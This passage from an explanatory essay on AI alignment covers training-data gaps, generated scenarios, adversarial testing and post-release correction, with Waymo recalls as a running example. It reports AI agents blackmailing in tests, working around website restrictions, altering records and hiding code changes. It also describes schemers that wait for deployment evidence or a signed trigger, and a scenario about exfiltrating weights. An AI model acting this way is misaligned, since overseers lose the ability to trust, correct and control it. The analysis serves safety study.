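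The cause of this behaviour is less clear than in the blackmail tests. A model might work around restrictions because it has seen too few examples of stopping at a restriction, or because training rewarded it for finishing tasks. In the second case, the data did cover the situation but reinforced the wrong choice, and more tasks with the same reward would make the behaviour worse.

### Broader training data

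Herd suggests filling gaps in the training data with generated scenarios about the decisions that worry people most, even if those decisions are far from the model's expected work. In one scenario, a user argues convincingly that the model must help copy its own parameters out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, the model realises that it could influence the people around it to make the world run in ways that almost everyone would prefer.

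Herd would vary the kinds of decision in these scenarios to extend the range of choices the model has practised. Herd would also vary their settings, lengths and details to teach the model to ignore whatever doesn't matter to the choice. Robotics researchers have had success with this second method. In a 2016 project that Herd cites, they varied the wall textures, lighting and furniture in a simulator, which helped a flying robot trained there to navigate real rooms.

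Most training would still concern ordinary tasks, so the extra burden might be small. The benefit could be large if evidence about the model's goals is scarce. For the ideal learner with a million-to-one prior, raising the share of distinguishing episodes from one in a million to 1 per cent cuts the number of episodes needed from 4 million to 400. Real networks need far more episodes, as the grid worlds showed, but a larger share of distinguishing episodes helps them too.

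A developer who adds missing situations to the training data must first decide the right answers, such as whether two-tined forks count as forks. Questions about an AI's proper influence over society are much harder, and a careless answer repeated across 100,000 generated scenarios could do more harm than leaving the scenarios out.

Herd's main worry is that such training could amount to lying to an intelligent system. In an extreme case, developers might train a system to seek power ruthlessly and reason extremely well, then add a final stage that teaches it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. Herd expects a strong reasoner to eventually decide it had been wrong about its goals. Real developers don't do this, but they do train models for several purposes at once, such as following instructions, solving hard problems and keeping users engaged. What the added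 scenarios teach is more likely to last if it agrees with the rest of the training. Herd thinks the scenarios could legitimately break the tie where the rest of the training leaves the system's goals open.

Herd acknowledges that there is little direct research on how broader training affects alignment, and doesn't expect such training to solve the problem alone. Broader training also doesn't directly address the possibility that a network has learned to pursue an objective of its own, as a schemer would. A schemer has good reason to give the right answer in every generated scenario.

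### Searching for failures

Developers can also look for gaps through adversarial testing, in which people or other models search for situations that make the system behave badly. The developer then trains the system on those situations. This can be far more efficient than waiting for failures. If one prompt in a million causes a failure, a random search needs about 3 million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. If a tester can narrow the search to a group in which one prompt in 1,000 causes a failure, the search needs only about 3,000.

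A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret because, like the regret-based methods for choosing mazes, a search can find only the situations it is able to reach. The rule of three can't be used to bound the failure rate, because the testers didn't choose situations at random from those in deployment. They may have missed the area where any failures would occur.

Some situations are also easier for a system to check than for a tester to produce. For example, a model might misbehave only after it sees a message with a valid digital signature from a particular bank. The model can easily verify the signature, but a tester can't forge it without the bank's secret key. In deployment, the bank routinely signs its messages. A scheming model that waits for convincing evidence that it has been deployed would be hard to catch for the same reason. Testers might get around this by directly changing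 the model's internal state so that it behaves as if it had seen the evidence, but they would need to know which state to change.

### Correcting mistakes after release

No one can find every gap in the training data before release, so developers also correct systems afterwards. Whether this is good enough depends mostly on how much damage a mistake can do. *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, defines a low-stakes setting as one where no small number of decisions matters very much. In such a setting, only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions, or even one, can do damage that later corrections can't undo.

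In a low-stakes setting, data eventually win. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of mistake that a system might make after release. Each costs $10, and the system makes each kind 50 times before retraining gets rid of it. The total cost is

$$1{,}000 \times 50 \times \$10 = \$500{,}000.$$

Over a billion uses, that is a twentieth of a cent per use, and the average cost keeps falling as the system continues to work. A worse prior might mean 5,000 kinds of mistake instead of 1,000, but the average would still fall towards zero. Novel situations aren't a fundamental problem either, as long as they don't appear faster than developers can deal with them, because the mistakes they cause become training data.

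Suppose one of the 1,000 kinds of mistake is irreversible and catastrophic. The other 999 can be handled as before, but even one instance of this kind is too many. The system has to make its first decision where this mistake is possible before anyone has data about what it will do, so the prior matters for that decision.

Even when stakes are low, somebody has to notice the mistakes and know what the right behaviour would have been. Christiano separates the problem of unfamiliar situations from the problem of giving good feedback, and low stakes make only the first easier. If raters prefer flattery, continued training will produce a more flattering system. Detection can also be slow. The Philadelphia police called it unacceptable that nobody detected and reported Claude's false tip for two months. The delay did little harm because nothing came of the tip.

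Waymo's recalls show both the value and the limits of correction. After the first closed-lane incidents, Waymo had data on the failures, engineers who knew what had gone wrong and the ability to update the software on every car within two weeks, but the incidents continued. Without figures for freeway miles, we can't tell from the counts whether the June update made them less frequent. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports a similar pattern with school buses. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations regulators are investigating happened after the update.

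Another correction was faster. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but there was a collision after something temporarily blocked the officer from view. According to Claims Journal, Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

When the software fix for closed lanes failed, Waymo and California took the cars off the freeways. According to ABC News, Waymo must provide evidence that the cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return. Anthropic similarly cut off live internet access in its evaluations. Both companies improved coverage by restricting where their systems operate instead of broadening training. This works for any situation that people can keep a system out of, even if they don't know how to train for it, and it can also lower the stakes. Requiring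 a person to approve irreversible actions has a similar effect.

These restrictions make a system less useful, so developers will be under pressure to relax them. They also work only if the system accepts them. A driverless car kept off the freeway doesn't plan to get back on, but a schemer might behave well until the restrictions are gone, so that its first serious failure comes where nobody can correct it.

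### Foreseen and unforeseen gaps

Objectors can make a reasonable case from this. Most deployment resembles training, as Waymo's millions of uneventful miles suggest. Developers can list the important exceptions and generate data for them instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. A system also doesn't need an example of every situation if it has learned a good general rule. Millidge's rule of playing safe when in doubt could, if applied widely, cover situations that nobody thought of.

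Progress on the blackmail tests supports them too. Anthropic says it has made substantial progress on the original tests since the work by Lynch and colleagues, so people were able to narrow the gap once they had identified it.

Critics answer that the dangerous gaps are the ones no one has listed. Developers can't write scenarios about choices they haven't imagined, and a new ability may create such a choice before anyone notices. Anthropic's more recent case studies of agents describe other failures, such as altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a human who was acting on the model's behalf. Fixing the blackmail behaviour evidently didn't produce a general rule against all of these, although the case studies alone don't show how common they are.

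The Waymo incidents don't fit either argument very well. They involved construction zones, police officers directing traffic and stopped school buses, all foreseeable situations that learner drivers study. So the critics are wrong if they think that only unforeseen gaps cause trouble, but the objectors are also too optimistic if they assume that a developer can easily fill a gap it has identified. Part of the difficulty is that cones, signs, barriers and temporary lanes can be arranged in countless ways, so generated data can include many construction zones without covering every kind.

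The incidents also pose a problem for the idea that caution will cover the situations still missing from the training data. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes a separate problem on faster roads, where a car might slow down but not stop when it detected a lane that could be too flooded to cross. Stopping in fast traffic is also dangerous, so it isn't obvious which choice is the cautious one. The closed-lane incidents may have involved a similar conflict, since Waymo thinks some cars gave too much weight to other hazards. An AI agent can usually take the easier option of stopping to ask, but Claude often worked around the restrictions it met on real websites.

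Cars and chatbots can provide only indirect evidence about schemers. None of Waymo's failures suggests a hidden goal, and they happened in public, where other drivers, police and regulators could see them. People can report only the failures they notice, so we should expect the known cases to be like these. Good behaviour in the situations developers thought to test doesn't show what a system would do in other situations, where its behaviour still depends on inductive bias.
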